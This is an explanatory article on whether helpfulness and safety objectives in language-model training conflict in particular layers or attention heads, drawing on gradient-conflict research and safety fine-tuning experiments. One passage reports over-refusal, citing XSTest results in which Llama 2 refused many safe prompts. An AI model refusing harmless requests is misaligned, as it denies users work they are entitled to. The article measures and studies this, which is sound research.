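# Where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict inside a language model

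## What does it mean for two objectives to conflict at one place in a network?

Developers of chat assistants train a large language model both to answer what people ask and to refuse, or otherwise handle safely, requests whose answers could hurt someone. The helpfulness objective is the training signal that rewards good answers. The harmlessness objective, which many papers call the safety objective, is the signal that rewards refusal or safe handling. Progress on one objective can reduce progress on the other, and researchers have tried to find out whether this happens in a few components of the network, which one could freeze or train separately, or more or less everywhere. Their answers differ partly because they mean different things by "conflict" and by "where".

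### A request that splits the objectives

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a complete, well-organized response to the request. People ranking the answers for helpfulness put the compliant one first, but those ranking for harmlessness put the refusal first.

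Most requests are not like this. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) compares a model's responses when harmlessness and helpfulness are weighted 80/20 with its responses when they are weighted equally. On a question about personal conduct, both responses tell the user to apologise, listen, take responsibility and behave differently, and they differ mainly in tone. So it makes little sense to ask whether the objectives conflict without specifying the prompts.

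Both objectives usually come out of the same procedure, preference training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an early version from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two candidate answers at each turn. Those working on helpfulness picked the more helpful one. Those working on harmlessness tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful one. The researchers then trained a preference model, or reward model, which gives a score r(p, y) to an answer y to a prompt p. Training lowers the loss

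$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, y^{+}) - r(p, y^{-})\big)$$

where y⁺ is the better answer of the pair, y⁻ the worse one, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the better answer scores well above the worse. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that it writes answers that score highly. The formula is the same for both objectives, and only the data differ.

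Helpfulness and harmlessness data differ a great deal. When Bai and colleagues trained preference models on only one of the two kinds of comparison, accuracy on the other fell far below chance. Accuracy would have been near 50 per cent if the objectives were unrelated, so these models were ranking many pairs backwards. Models trained on a mixture learned both objectives, and larger models did better. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss tenfold cut helpfulness accuracy by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion.

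Those two datasets contain different conversations, though, so some of the opposition may come from the prompts. Dai and colleagues removed that ambiguity by having annotators rank the same pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, did something similar for a public dataset. But the safety labels only mark the safer of two answers, and often both are unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that an automatic filter judged 82.2 per cent of the preferred answers in 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs to be unsafe. Training on such pairs pushes a model towards milder harm, which need not be the same direction as refusal.

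Newer training reduces the disagreement between the two objectives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a method OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward for an answer is its helpfulness score times its safety score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal gets little, but a refusal that offers safe alternatives can get a substantial reward. Because this reward combines the two signals into one number, anyone who wants to locate a conflict has to separate them again.

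### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model, and each layer adds something to it.

A layer has two main parts, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and adds a weighted blend of the information those tokens carry to the current token's hidden state. The MLP works on one token at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons responds to some pattern in the hidden state and, when active, adds its own fixed vector to that state. After the last layer, the output matrix converts the final hidden state into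 one score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores set the probabilities of the next token. A reward model instead converts the final hidden state into a single number.

Weights are the numbers that training changes and that stay fixed while the model answers. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular prompt, such as the hidden state or a neuron's output. Gradients are computed for weights, and representations consist of activations. A "place" can be a layer, a head, a neuron or a subspace, which is a set of directions in weight or activation space that need not correspond to any single component.

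### Gradients that oppose each other

A training step changes the weights slightly so as to lower a loss. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight. It points the way in which the loss rises fastest, so training steps in the opposite direction. Write g_help and g_safe for the gradients of the helpfulness and harmlessness losses. If a small step of size α follows the helpfulness gradient downhill, the harmlessness loss changes by about

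$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\alpha \; g_{\text{help}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

as Shi, Li and colleagues derive in *Recon* (2023) for any two tasks that share weights. The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If the inner product is negative, the step that helps one objective hurts the other. Dividing it by the lengths (norms) of both gradients gives their cosine, which runs from −1 for exact opposition to +1 for the same direction. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine is negative, and gradient conflict has kept that meaning since. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the same test inside a language model, to the gradient of a user's own fine-tuning task and a safety gradient.

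Even when two gradients have a negative cosine, following their average still lowers the combined loss, as Yu and colleagues point out. They expect real damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. In that case, the small-step estimate overstates the gain on the dominant task and understates the harm to the other.

The cosine also depends on the stage of training. Suppose a single weight w has a helpfulness loss of (w − 1)² and a harmlessness loss of (w + 1)². The first is lowest at w = 1 and the second at w = −1, so no value of w minimizes both. At w = 3 the slopes are 4 and 8, so lowering w reduces both losses. The gradients conflict only once w has dropped below 1. The cosine measured before safety training can therefore differ from the cosine measured near its end, even when both measurements are correct.

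Whether two objectives conflict also depends on the type of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues, under an assumption about how gradients decompose, that this gives the gradients of different tasks a large common component and keeps their cosine above zero. In reinforcement-learning methods such as GRPO, which grade each answer relative to others for the same prompt, the weights on the answers sum to zero, so the common component cancels. The same paper measures practical interference by the inner product, because the cosine ignores the size of the gradients.

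### How the whole-network cosine hides its layers

Size matters most when one adds layers together. The gradient over the whole network is just the layers' gradients laid end to end, so its inner product is the sum of the layers' inner products. The whole-network cosine is then

$$\cos = \sum_{l} w_l \cos_l, \qquad w_l = \frac{\|g_{\text{help},l}\| \, \|g_{\text{safe},l}\|}{\|g_{\text{help}}\| \, \|g_{\text{safe}}\|}$$

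where cos_l is the per-layer cosine, computed on the weights of layer l only. It is an average of the per-layer cosines in which layers with large gradients count for more. Suppose a network has three layers, and that in each layer the two objectives have gradients of equal norm.

| Layer | Norm of each gradient | Per-layer cosine | Inner product | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.2 | 3 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.8 | 9/11 |
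| 2 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 1/11 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 1/11 |
| Whole network | √11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The whole-network cosine is 0, although two of the three layers conflict sharply. To first order, a helpfulness step on all three layers leaves the harmlessness loss unchanged. The same step lowers that loss by 1.8α if applied only to layer 1, and raises it by 1.8α if applied only to layers 2 and 3. This difference is the basis for the hope that one can train some layers and leave others unchanged.

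A layer can also have a strongly negative cosine but almost no effect on either loss. If both gradients in layer 3 had norm 0.1, its cosine could stay at −0.9 while its inner product shrank to −0.009, and the layer would still stand out on a chart of per-layer cosines. The weights in the formula add up to 1 only when both gradients are spread over the layers in the same proportions. If the helpfulness gradient had norms 3, 1 and 1 across the layers and the harmlessness gradient had norms 1, 1 and 3, the weights would add up to 7/11. Two objectives that act mostly on different layers therefore have a whole-network cosine close to zero, whatever their cosines within each layer.

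### Three claims under one name

Someone who reports that the conflict is in layer 14, for example, may mean that the two objectives' gradients oppose each other there. This claim applies only to the next small training step. A negative cosine similarity between the gradients for that layer's weights supports it if the result recurs on new batches of prompts, since a gradient estimated from a few hundred examples is noisy.

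Or the claim may be that changing layer 14 damages the other objective, which has to be shown by intervention. One can switch off a head and count how many test answers or refusals change, which measures the head's functional sensitivity. One can also run safety training on one part alone, with everything else frozen, and compare the lost ability with the loss from training equally many weights elsewhere. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional sensitivity from gradient opposition, because a head can show strong opposition and still be redundant, and multiplies the two measures to score conflict in each head. The paper treats gradient conflict as necessary but not sufficient for risk. It is doubtful that gradient conflict is necessary, because the cosine between the gradients describes only small steps from the starting point. A long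 training run, or zeroing a head outright, can ruin a skill whose gradient was initially at right angles to the safety gradient.

Conflict at one place can also mean that both objectives use the same representation there. This is a claim about activations, and overlap alone is weak evidence for it. A neuron that responds to chemistry questions could be active in both good answers and good refusals without making either worse. A shared neuron or direction would count as a conflict if the two objectives need it to take different values. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) tests for this by copying the activity of shared neurons from single-objective reward models into one that learned both objectives.

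These claims can point to different layers of the same model. If the middle layers detect whether a request is dangerous and a later layer uses the result to produce a refusal, a search for shared neurons would identify the middle layers, because both objectives benefit from accurate detection. The two objectives' gradients may well agree there. They would conflict in the later layer, because the objectives differ on how readily the model should refuse. An ablation study might identify a third location because no other part of the network can compensate for its removal.

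### What stands in for helpfulness

The location of the conflict can also depend on how helpfulness is measured. Human preference, as in the datasets above, is the most direct measure. Many studies use utility instead, usually accuracy on tests of knowledge or mathematics, because it is easy to score. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, represents general ability by the gradients of losses on a few small datasets for skills such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness. The loss of general ability that comes with safety training is called the alignment tax.

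The alignment tax varies with the model and the test. In 2022 Bai and colleagues found that preference training lowered test scores in their small models but maintained or improved them in those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. When Cai and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to all attention heads, the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 91.0 to 24.2 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 68.6 to 67.8 per cent. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both scores dropped. Cai and colleagues computed their utility gradients on MMLU questions, so those gradients may not identify the weights that arithmetic depends on.

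A third measure is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6 per cent. A model can over-refuse without losing knowledge or mathematical ability, so over-refusal and the alignment tax may originate in different parts of the network.

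Tests of harmlessness also rely on proxies, and most count refusals. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also asked which of two harmless answers was better, which made its labels less clear-cut. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 78.0 per cent of its harmlessness pairs, against 89.1 per cent for an earlier benchmark that separates only refusals from harmful answers.

The same choice applies to the calibration set, the small sample of prompts on which a study measures conflict or sensitivity. For safety, Cai and colleagues used 500 harmful prompts and left out benign ones to isolate the gradient of refusal. A model could lower the loss on these prompts by refusing everything. A study would need both dangerous requests and harmless look-alikes in its sample to find where the model learns to tell them apart.

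## What has multitask learning found about which layers conflict?

Most of the tools for measuring gradient conflict come from multitask learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. The network is usually an image model, which might label each pixel of a street scene and estimate how far away it is. The tasks share most of the layers, called the backbone, and each task has a few final layers of its own, called its head. Networks sometimes perform worse on a task after joint training than after training on that task alone, and researchers usually suspect that conflicting gradients in the shared layers are the cause.

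### Removing conflict without locating it

PCGrad, the method that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 along with their definition of conflict, takes no account of layers. It treats the shared weights as one long list and computes a single inner product for each pair of tasks. If that is negative, it replaces the gradient g_i with

$$g_i' = g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$$

PCGrad subtracts from g_i the part that points against g_j, leaving a vector at right angles to g_j. It does the same to g_j and averages the results. Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Their plain average, (0, 0.5), is at right angles to the first gradient, so a small training step does not lower the first task's loss. After projection the gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). A small step based on their average, (0.25, 0.75), lowers both losses. Researchers have since used the rule in safety training.

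PCGrad works on the whole list at once, so it changes nothing when conflict in some layers cancels against agreement in others, as in the earlier three-layer example. It also does little to stop new conflicts from arising. Shi and colleagues recorded the cosines at every training step, with and without several methods of this kind. In one of their datasets, Multi-Fashion+MNIST, each image combines an item of clothing with a handwritten digit, and the network has to identify both. Under plain joint training, 12.6 per cent of the gradient pairs had a cosine below −0.01, compared with 12.1 per cent under PCGrad. On CityScapes, a dataset of street scenes, PCGrad left slightly more of the stronger conflicts than plain training did.

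### Recon's ranking of layers

Shi and colleagues concluded that the conflict comes from the way tasks share weights, and they designed Recon to change the sharing. For each shared layer k, Recon computes the per-layer cosine for every pair of tasks and counts the pairs that fall below a threshold S, which lies between −1 and 0. The count is the layer's S-conflict score:

$$s^{(k)} = \#\{(i,j) : \cos \phi_{ij}^{(k)} < S\}$$

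Recon adds up these scores over the first quarter of training and picks the K layers with the highest totals. It then gives each task its own copy of those layers and trains the new network from scratch. With only two objectives there is a single pair, so a layer's total is the number of training steps at which its cosine fell below S. The total therefore doesn't depend on how large the layer's gradients are.

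The thresholds in the experiments ranged from −0.1 to 0, and K from 22 to 85 layers. The table compares joint training with and without Recon. Each score is the average relative change in performance compared with single-task networks, so a positive score means joint training helped.

| Dataset | Tasks | Shared weights made separate | Joint training | With Recon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Fashion+MNIST | 2 | 1.42% | −0.94% | −0.33% |
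| CelebA (faces) | 40 | 1.46% | +0.55% | +1.92% |
| CityScapes (streets) | 2 | 12.77% | −79.32% | −12.63% |
| NYUv2 (interiors) | 3 | 0.26% | +0.75% | +4.14% |
| PASCAL-Context (varied scenes) | 4 | 9.80% | −4.82% | −0.66% |

The gains are consistent, but the large one on CityScapes comes almost entirely from the relative error in depth, which fell from 116.0 to 43.2. That is still above the 30.0 of a network trained on depth alone. The accuracy of the pixel labels hardly changed.

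It is less clear that the gains come from picking the layers that conflict. For comparison, Shi and colleagues made 25 randomly chosen layers task-specific on Multi-Fashion+MNIST, using CAGrad, another method that adjusts gradients. In three attempts, accuracy on the second task was 64.4, 87.6 and 87.7 per cent, compared with 89.7 per cent for the layers Recon chose. But a network that shared every layer reached 88.9 per cent. Leftover conflict cannot explain why separating random layers did worse than separating none, so the random layers are a weak baseline.

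A better comparison is with separating the first 25 layers of the network, which gave 98.2 and 89.2 per cent on the two tasks, against 98.3 and 89.7 for Recon. Separating the last 25 layers gave 97.6 and 89.1 per cent and nearly doubled the size of the model. (The published labels for "first" and "last" appear to be swapped, since the last layers of this network are by far the largest and the reported model sizes fit only the reverse reading.) Recon still does better, but separating the first 25 layers, which requires no measurement of conflict, achieves most of Recon's improvement on one task and part of it on the other.

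Recon's theoretical argument does not single out conflicting layers either. Shi and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the gradients, one small step lowers the combined loss further if a layer is separate than if it is shared. When two tasks have equal weights and gradients of equal norm in that layer, the extra reduction works out as

$$\alpha \,\|g\|^2 (1 - \cos\phi)$$

which is positive for any cosine below 1. Gradient size can easily outweigh direction here. A layer where the gradients have norm 3 and a cosine of +0.2 gives an extra reduction of 7.2α. One with norm 1 and a cosine of −0.9 gives only 1.9α. By this argument one should separate the layer on which the tasks agree.

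### Which layers the rankings pick

Shi and colleagues do not name the chosen layers in their text, but Recon seems to pick mostly layers with few weights. In ResNet18, the network they used for Multi-Fashion+MNIST, separating Recon's 25 layers enlarged the model from 42.8 to 43.4 megabytes, while separating 25 random layers enlarged it to between 73 and 84 megabytes.

Part of the reason may be chance, because small layers cross a fixed threshold more often even when the tasks are unrelated. The cosine between two random directions in a space of d dimensions is typically about 1/√d away from zero. In a layer with 100 weights, two unrelated gradients would have a cosine below −0.1 about 16 per cent of the time, but in a layer with a million weights this would practically never happen. Cosines from layers or other components of very different sizes, such as attention heads and whole MLPs, are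 therefore not comparable unless they are corrected for size.

The ranking is also stable. Layers moved by less than 2.4 places on average between stages of training, and by less than two places when Shi and colleagues switched training methods. For ResNet18, Recon chose exactly the same layers for the 40 facial attributes in CelebA as for clothes and digits. For SegNet, a network that labels pixels, 38 of 40 layers matched across two datasets, as did 17 of 25 for a version of SegNet with attention.

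Shi and colleagues infer that the architecture largely determines which layers conflict. They see this as convenient because one search can serve many datasets, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to locate a particular conflict. If faces and digits yield the same list of layers, we may learn little about faces or digits from it. Likewise, a layer of a chat model that stands out for helpfulness and harmlessness might stand out just as much for unrelated objectives, such as French and arithmetic. Running the same ranking on such a pair would show whether it does.

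Work on speech locates the conflict more precisely. Saif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Soups*, trained models to transcribe speech in five languages and to translate four of them into English. In 20 to 30 per cent of the backbone layers, the cosines were persistently and strongly negative. These layers were mostly in the early blocks, which process low-level features of the sound, and the deeper blocks showed no conflict. After 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the researchers applied their conflict-avoiding calculation only to the conflicting layers. This reduced memory use from 14.7 to 12.8 gigabytes and the time per epoch from 4.1 to 3.7 hours, while the average word error rate stayed at 18.4 per cent.

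This is the clearest evidence here that conflict can persist in a minority of layers, and that a method can ignore the others with no measurable loss in performance. It also suggests that treating the last shared layer as representative of the whole backbone, as some methods do to save compute, is risky. But the languages come from different recordings, and differences in sound matter most in early layers. Some of the conflict in those layers may therefore be between French and German audio rather than between transcription and translation.

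### Whether conflict predicts performance

Locating conflict is useful only if conflict harms the model. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) studied scalarization, the simplest form of multitask training, which minimizes a weighted average of the task losses. For many model sizes and learning rates, they measured the share of task pairs in each epoch whose gradients had a negative cosine. Very high shares were associated with poor performance, as in early training. Lower shares had little relation to performance, and conflicts often became more frequent towards the end of training, while the loss was still falling.

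That late rise is to be expected. At a minimum of the average of two losses, which is the best compromise between the two objectives, the gradients sum to zero. Unless both are zero, they are equal and opposite, so their cosine is −1, which is total conflict. A negative cosine late in training may therefore mean only that the network has learned to balance the two objectives well.

The number of conflicts also depends on settings unrelated to the tasks. On Taskonomy, a large dataset of indoor scenes, changing the learning rate produced about 27 times as much variance in the share of conflicts as changing the model's width. Yet larger models generally gained more from joint training. Royer and colleagues also compared PCGrad with a plain average of the losses. On CelebA, accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.18 per cent with PCGrad and 91.23 per cent with the plain average. On DomainNet, where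 one network classifies photographs, sketches and other kinds of picture, a small model scored 42.8 per cent with PCGrad and 46.8 per cent with the plain average. The DomainNet comparison is a little unfair to PCGrad, because its designers did not have multiple domains in mind.

These results undermine the inference that opposing gradients are what limits the model's performance. They do not refute Recon, which changes the architecture and does not alter the gradients directly. Royer and colleagues report that conflicts behave differently across layers, but they compare performance with overall conflict counts.

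In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) asked how much conflict depends on having several tasks. Recognizing a cat from a pair of eyes behind a plant and recognizing one from a curled-up ball of fur are the same task, but they may require different features. The researchers therefore compared pairs of gradients from two tasks on the same image with pairs from two images on the same task, throughout training.

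On CityScapes, the cosines between tasks stayed entirely within the range of the cosines between images. On CelebA it was mostly the other way round. The share of individual weights that the two gradients pushed in opposite directions was similar for both kinds of pair in every experiment. Only the sizes of the gradients set the tasks apart consistently. The researchers measured this with

$$\frac{2\,\|g\|\,\|g'\|}{\|g\|^2 + \|g'\|^2}$$

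which is 1 for gradients of equal norm and 0.6 when one is three times as long as the other. On average it was lower between tasks than between images in all their settings. Elich and colleagues admit that the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests a control that any study of safety training could run, which is to compute the cosine between two batches of harmful prompts, or between two batches of ordinary questions. If the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients differ no more than two batches of the same kind, there is no conflict between the objectives to locate.

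The best evidence from language models concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text, treating each language or kind of text as a task. The cosines between the tasks' gradients began high and declined during training, but they seldom fell below −0.1 between languages and remained mostly positive between kinds of English text. PCGrad performed about as well as mixing the data because there was rarely anything to correct.

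There is a contrast with vision, but it is smaller than it looks because the studies use different thresholds for conflict. A cosine of −0.1 falls into the most severe category in Shi and colleagues' tables. In joint training on NYUv2, 24 per cent of the cosines were below −0.08, and on Multi-Fashion+MNIST only 1.3 per cent were below −0.03. So some vision tasks conflict much more than languages do, while others hardly conflict.

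Li and colleagues then adjusted the mix of training data according to the size and noisiness of each task's gradient. Starting from an equal mix, this raised the 750-million-parameter model's average accuracy on four tests from 46.4 to 47.6 per cent. Together with Elich and colleagues' finding, this result makes gradient size at least as promising a target as gradient direction.

### Gradients from different inputs

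Cosines sometimes predict the outcome of joint training. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, studied networks that predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity. Across 66 pairs of toxicity tests, the cosine had a correlation of 0.71 with the benefit of training on both tests together. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3 per cent on average, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8 per cent. The second group includes pairs whose gradients mildly agreed, so harm began above a cosine of zero.

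This result is compatible with Royer and colleagues' findings. They mostly tracked how the number of conflicts changed over time and across training settings, whereas Zhang and Cheng compared different pairs of tasks under the same settings. When Royer and colleagues looked at pairs, they too found a pattern, with DomainNet's collection of quick doodles standing out for both its conflicts and its poor results in joint training.

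Zhang and Cheng argue that cosines carry such information only if the two tasks share enough inputs. They define overlap as the number of molecules measured for both tasks divided by the number measured for either. They use the correlation between the measured properties as the ground truth, since two side effects that tend to occur with the same drugs should have gradients that agree. They then split the molecules at random so that the tasks share fewer and fewer of them, and check how well the cosines still follow the true correlations.

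| Overlap | Correlation between cosines and true task relations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.15 |

Zhang and Cheng put the threshold at about 30 per cent and recommend at least 40. The exact number deserves little trust. They say they used SIDER, a database of drug side effects, but their results cover 66 pairs of tasks and SIDER has 351 pairs. The ground truth also becomes less reliable as overlap shrinks, because it depends on the shared molecules, and they attribute half of the decline to this. They tested only molecules and expect the threshold to vary in other fields.

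Their theoretical claim, that gradients from disjoint inputs carry no information about how tasks relate, is too strong. Two large random samples from the same population give nearly the same average gradient, so it makes little difference whether both tasks use the same sample. Disjoint inputs become a serious problem when they also differ in kind, which a random split does not test.

Safety studies typically compute the harmlessness gradient on dangerous requests and the helpfulness or utility gradient on ordinary questions. The two sets have no prompts in common, and they differ in topic, wording and length.

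The arithmetic of a single layer shows what this does to the cosine. Suppose a weight matrix receives the input vector h for some token, and δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient for that token is the product of the two vectors, δhᵀ. For two tokens from different prompts, the cosine between the gradients is then

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \cos(\delta_1, \delta_2)\,\cos(h_1, h_2)$$

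The first factor compares the output changes that would reduce each loss, and the second compares the inputs. If the first factor is −0.8 in two layers, and the inputs have a cosine of 0.9 in one layer and 0.1 in the other, the gradient cosines are −0.72 and −0.08. On a chart of gradient cosines, the conflict would appear mostly in the first layer, although the losses oppose each other equally in both and only the similarity of the inputs differs. The gradient of a whole batch is a sum of such products, so the effect is still present there but harder to see.

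### From vision networks to chat models

The per-layer cosine and the S-conflict score apply to a transformer without modification, and so do the controls: an unrelated pair of objectives, two batches of the same objective, and a correction for layer size. The lists of conflicting layers do not carry over, because they depend closely on the architecture. Li and colleagues' finding of low conflict may not carry over either. In pretraining, every task rewards accurate prediction of text, so learning German rarely makes English worse, but helpfulness and harmlessness can reward opposite answers to the same request.

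The optimizer also affects whether two objectives conflict. Language models usually train with Adam, which divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size. This rescaling changes the direction of the step, so two objectives whose raw gradients have a negative inner product can still benefit from each other's updates, and the reverse can also happen. Elich and colleagues found that Adam did better than simpler gradient descent in most of their vision experiments.

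The largest difference between multitask vision networks and chat models is that the vision networks have a separate head for each task. A vision network produces both a depth map and pixel labels for every image, so it can always run each task's private layers. A chat model gives one answer to a request that isn't labeled as harmful or harmless. To use separate copies of a layer for helpfulness and harmlessness, the model would first need a way to select the right copy, and making that selection is a large part of what safety training is supposed to teach. Saif and colleagues leave open whether their method would work in models whose tasks share a single decoder, the part that produces the output.

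Having a single output also limits what the cosine can show about which layers conflict. Suppose a reward model scores two answers that people rank one way for helpfulness and the other way for harmlessness. Both losses depend only on the difference between the two scores, and the two objectives push that difference in opposite directions, so their gradients have a cosine of exactly −1 in every layer. Using identical inputs removes the distortion from the prompts, but the cosine can then differ between layers only when the gradients of many pairs are added up. Those differences depend on which pairs are in the calibration set.

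## Is the conflict concentrated in a few attention heads or layers?

Cai and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to locate the conflict inside chat models. Their method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), gives every attention head a conflict score before safety training begins. They then trained some heads and froze the rest to test whether the scores predicted the loss of general ability, known as the alignment tax. They conclude that this loss comes mainly from updating a small group of high-conflict heads. If so, developers could avoid most of it by freezing those heads during safety training.

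The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-v0.2. The main experiments concern each head's query matrix. A head multiplies the current token's hidden state by its query matrix and the earlier tokens' hidden states by its key matrix, then compares the results to determine how relevant each earlier token is. The value matrix sets what information the head passes on. Training only the query matrices therefore changes which tokens a head draws on, but not what information it takes from them.

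### How CAST scores a head

For each head h, Cai and colleagues compute a safety gradient on 500 openly harmful prompts and a utility gradient on 500 MMLU questions. The prompts come from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes. They turn the cosine between the two gradients into a number from 0 to 1:

$$O(h) = \frac{1 - \cos\big(g_{\text{safe}}(h),\, g_{\text{util}}(h)\big)}{2}$$

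O is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are exactly opposite.

Next they switch the head off and measure how far MMLU accuracy and the refusal rate move, in either direction. They convert each change into a percentile rank between 0 and 1, written R_gen for MMLU and R_safe for refusal, and combine the ranks into a sensitivity term. The conflict score is the product of the two parts:

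$$S(h) = \exp\big(R_{\text{gen}}(h) - R_{\text{safe}}(h)\big), \qquad C(h) = O(h)\, S(h)$$

Four invented heads show how the score behaves.

| Head | Cosine | O | MMLU rank | Refusal rank | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.26 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.01 | 1.27 |
| 2 | −0.26 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 3 | +0.34 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.01 | 0.66 |
| 4 | −0.26 | 0.63 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

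Head 3 scores twice as high as head 2, although head 3's gradients agree and head 2's oppose each other. Head 4 has the same S as a head whose removal changes nothing, even though both behaviours depend heavily on head 4 and might be expected to conflict most there. C is therefore closer to an estimate of how much MMLU accuracy is at risk, relative to safety, than to gradient conflict as defined earlier.

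The refusal rank may have had little influence in practice. When Cai and colleagues sort the heads by S alone, the four quarters average 2.38, 1.86, 1.45 and 1.13 in both Llama and Qwen. Under the formula, the lowest quarter should average below 1 unless many heads tie, because the two sets of ranks otherwise have the same mean. Raising e to the power of a single percentile rank would give 2.41, 1.87, 1.46 and 1.14, very close to the published numbers. One possible reason is that switching off a single head almost never changed the refusal rate, so most heads tied for the lowest refusal rank. The score would then be gradient opposition times importance for MMLU.

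### Training a quarter of the heads at a time

Cai and colleagues sorted the heads by C, split them into four equal buckets and trained one bucket at a time. They trained on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, split evenly between plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests and harmless counterparts of each. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on to each matrix. For comparison, they also trained all the heads, and a random quarter of them.

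In the table, "general" is the average score on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and two mathematics tests, GSM8K and the harder MATH. "Safety" is the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely, averaged over three sets of prompts.

| Heads trained | Llama general | Llama safety | Qwen general | Qwen safety | Mistral general | Mistral safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
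| None | 66.10 | 67.22 | 76.89 | 57.33 | 35.47 | 50.11 |
| All | 36.78 | 90.61 | 49.91 | 88.67 | 26.07 | 73.03 |
| Random quarter | 57.81 | 94.43 | 70.47 | 78.56 | 30.86 | 66.07 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.02 | 91.79 | 54.83 | 77.32 | 19.27 | 70.22 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.34 | 92.62 | 73.29 | 81.50 | 32.54 | 65.14 |

After training, all three models kept more general ability with the lowest-conflict quarter of attention heads than with the highest-conflict quarter. The best evidence for the conflict score comes from MMLU, where Llama's accuracy was 48.5, 52.4, 52.5 and 55.7 per cent from the highest-conflict quarter to the lowest. Accuracy also rose at each step in Qwen and Mistral. If the score were unrelated to accuracy, this order would occur by chance once in 24 times in one model and about once in 14,000 times in all three. So the choice of heads matters, at least for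 accuracy on MMLU, which also supplied the utility gradients.

### The effect of training fewer heads

Most of the improvement over training every head doesn't depend on the scores, though. In Llama, training only the lowest-conflict quarter of heads saved 24.6 points of general ability, and training a random quarter saved 21.0. The random quarter achieved 86 per cent of the saving in Llama, 88 per cent in Qwen and 74 per cent in Mistral. Choosing heads by score added 1.7 to 3.5 points. In Llama and Mistral, the random quarter was also slightly safer.

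Training fewer heads changes the model less, which protects general ability whether or not helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in those heads. In Qwen and Mistral, it also made the models less safe than training all the heads did, so part of the preserved ability there comes from weaker safety training. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar benefit without a safety objective. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, instruction-following and coding, training the half of the heads with the largest gradients often matched or beat training all of them. It also generally beat training a random half, so the choice of heads, and not only their number, had some effect there too.

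Another experiment by Cai and colleagues fits less well with the idea that the harmful heads are a small group. They trained increasing shares of Llama's heads, starting from either the top or the bottom of the ranking.

| Share of heads trained | Highest scores first | Lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 56.02 | 61.34 |
| 50% | 54.78 | 57.93 |
| 75% | 57.83 | 55.97 |
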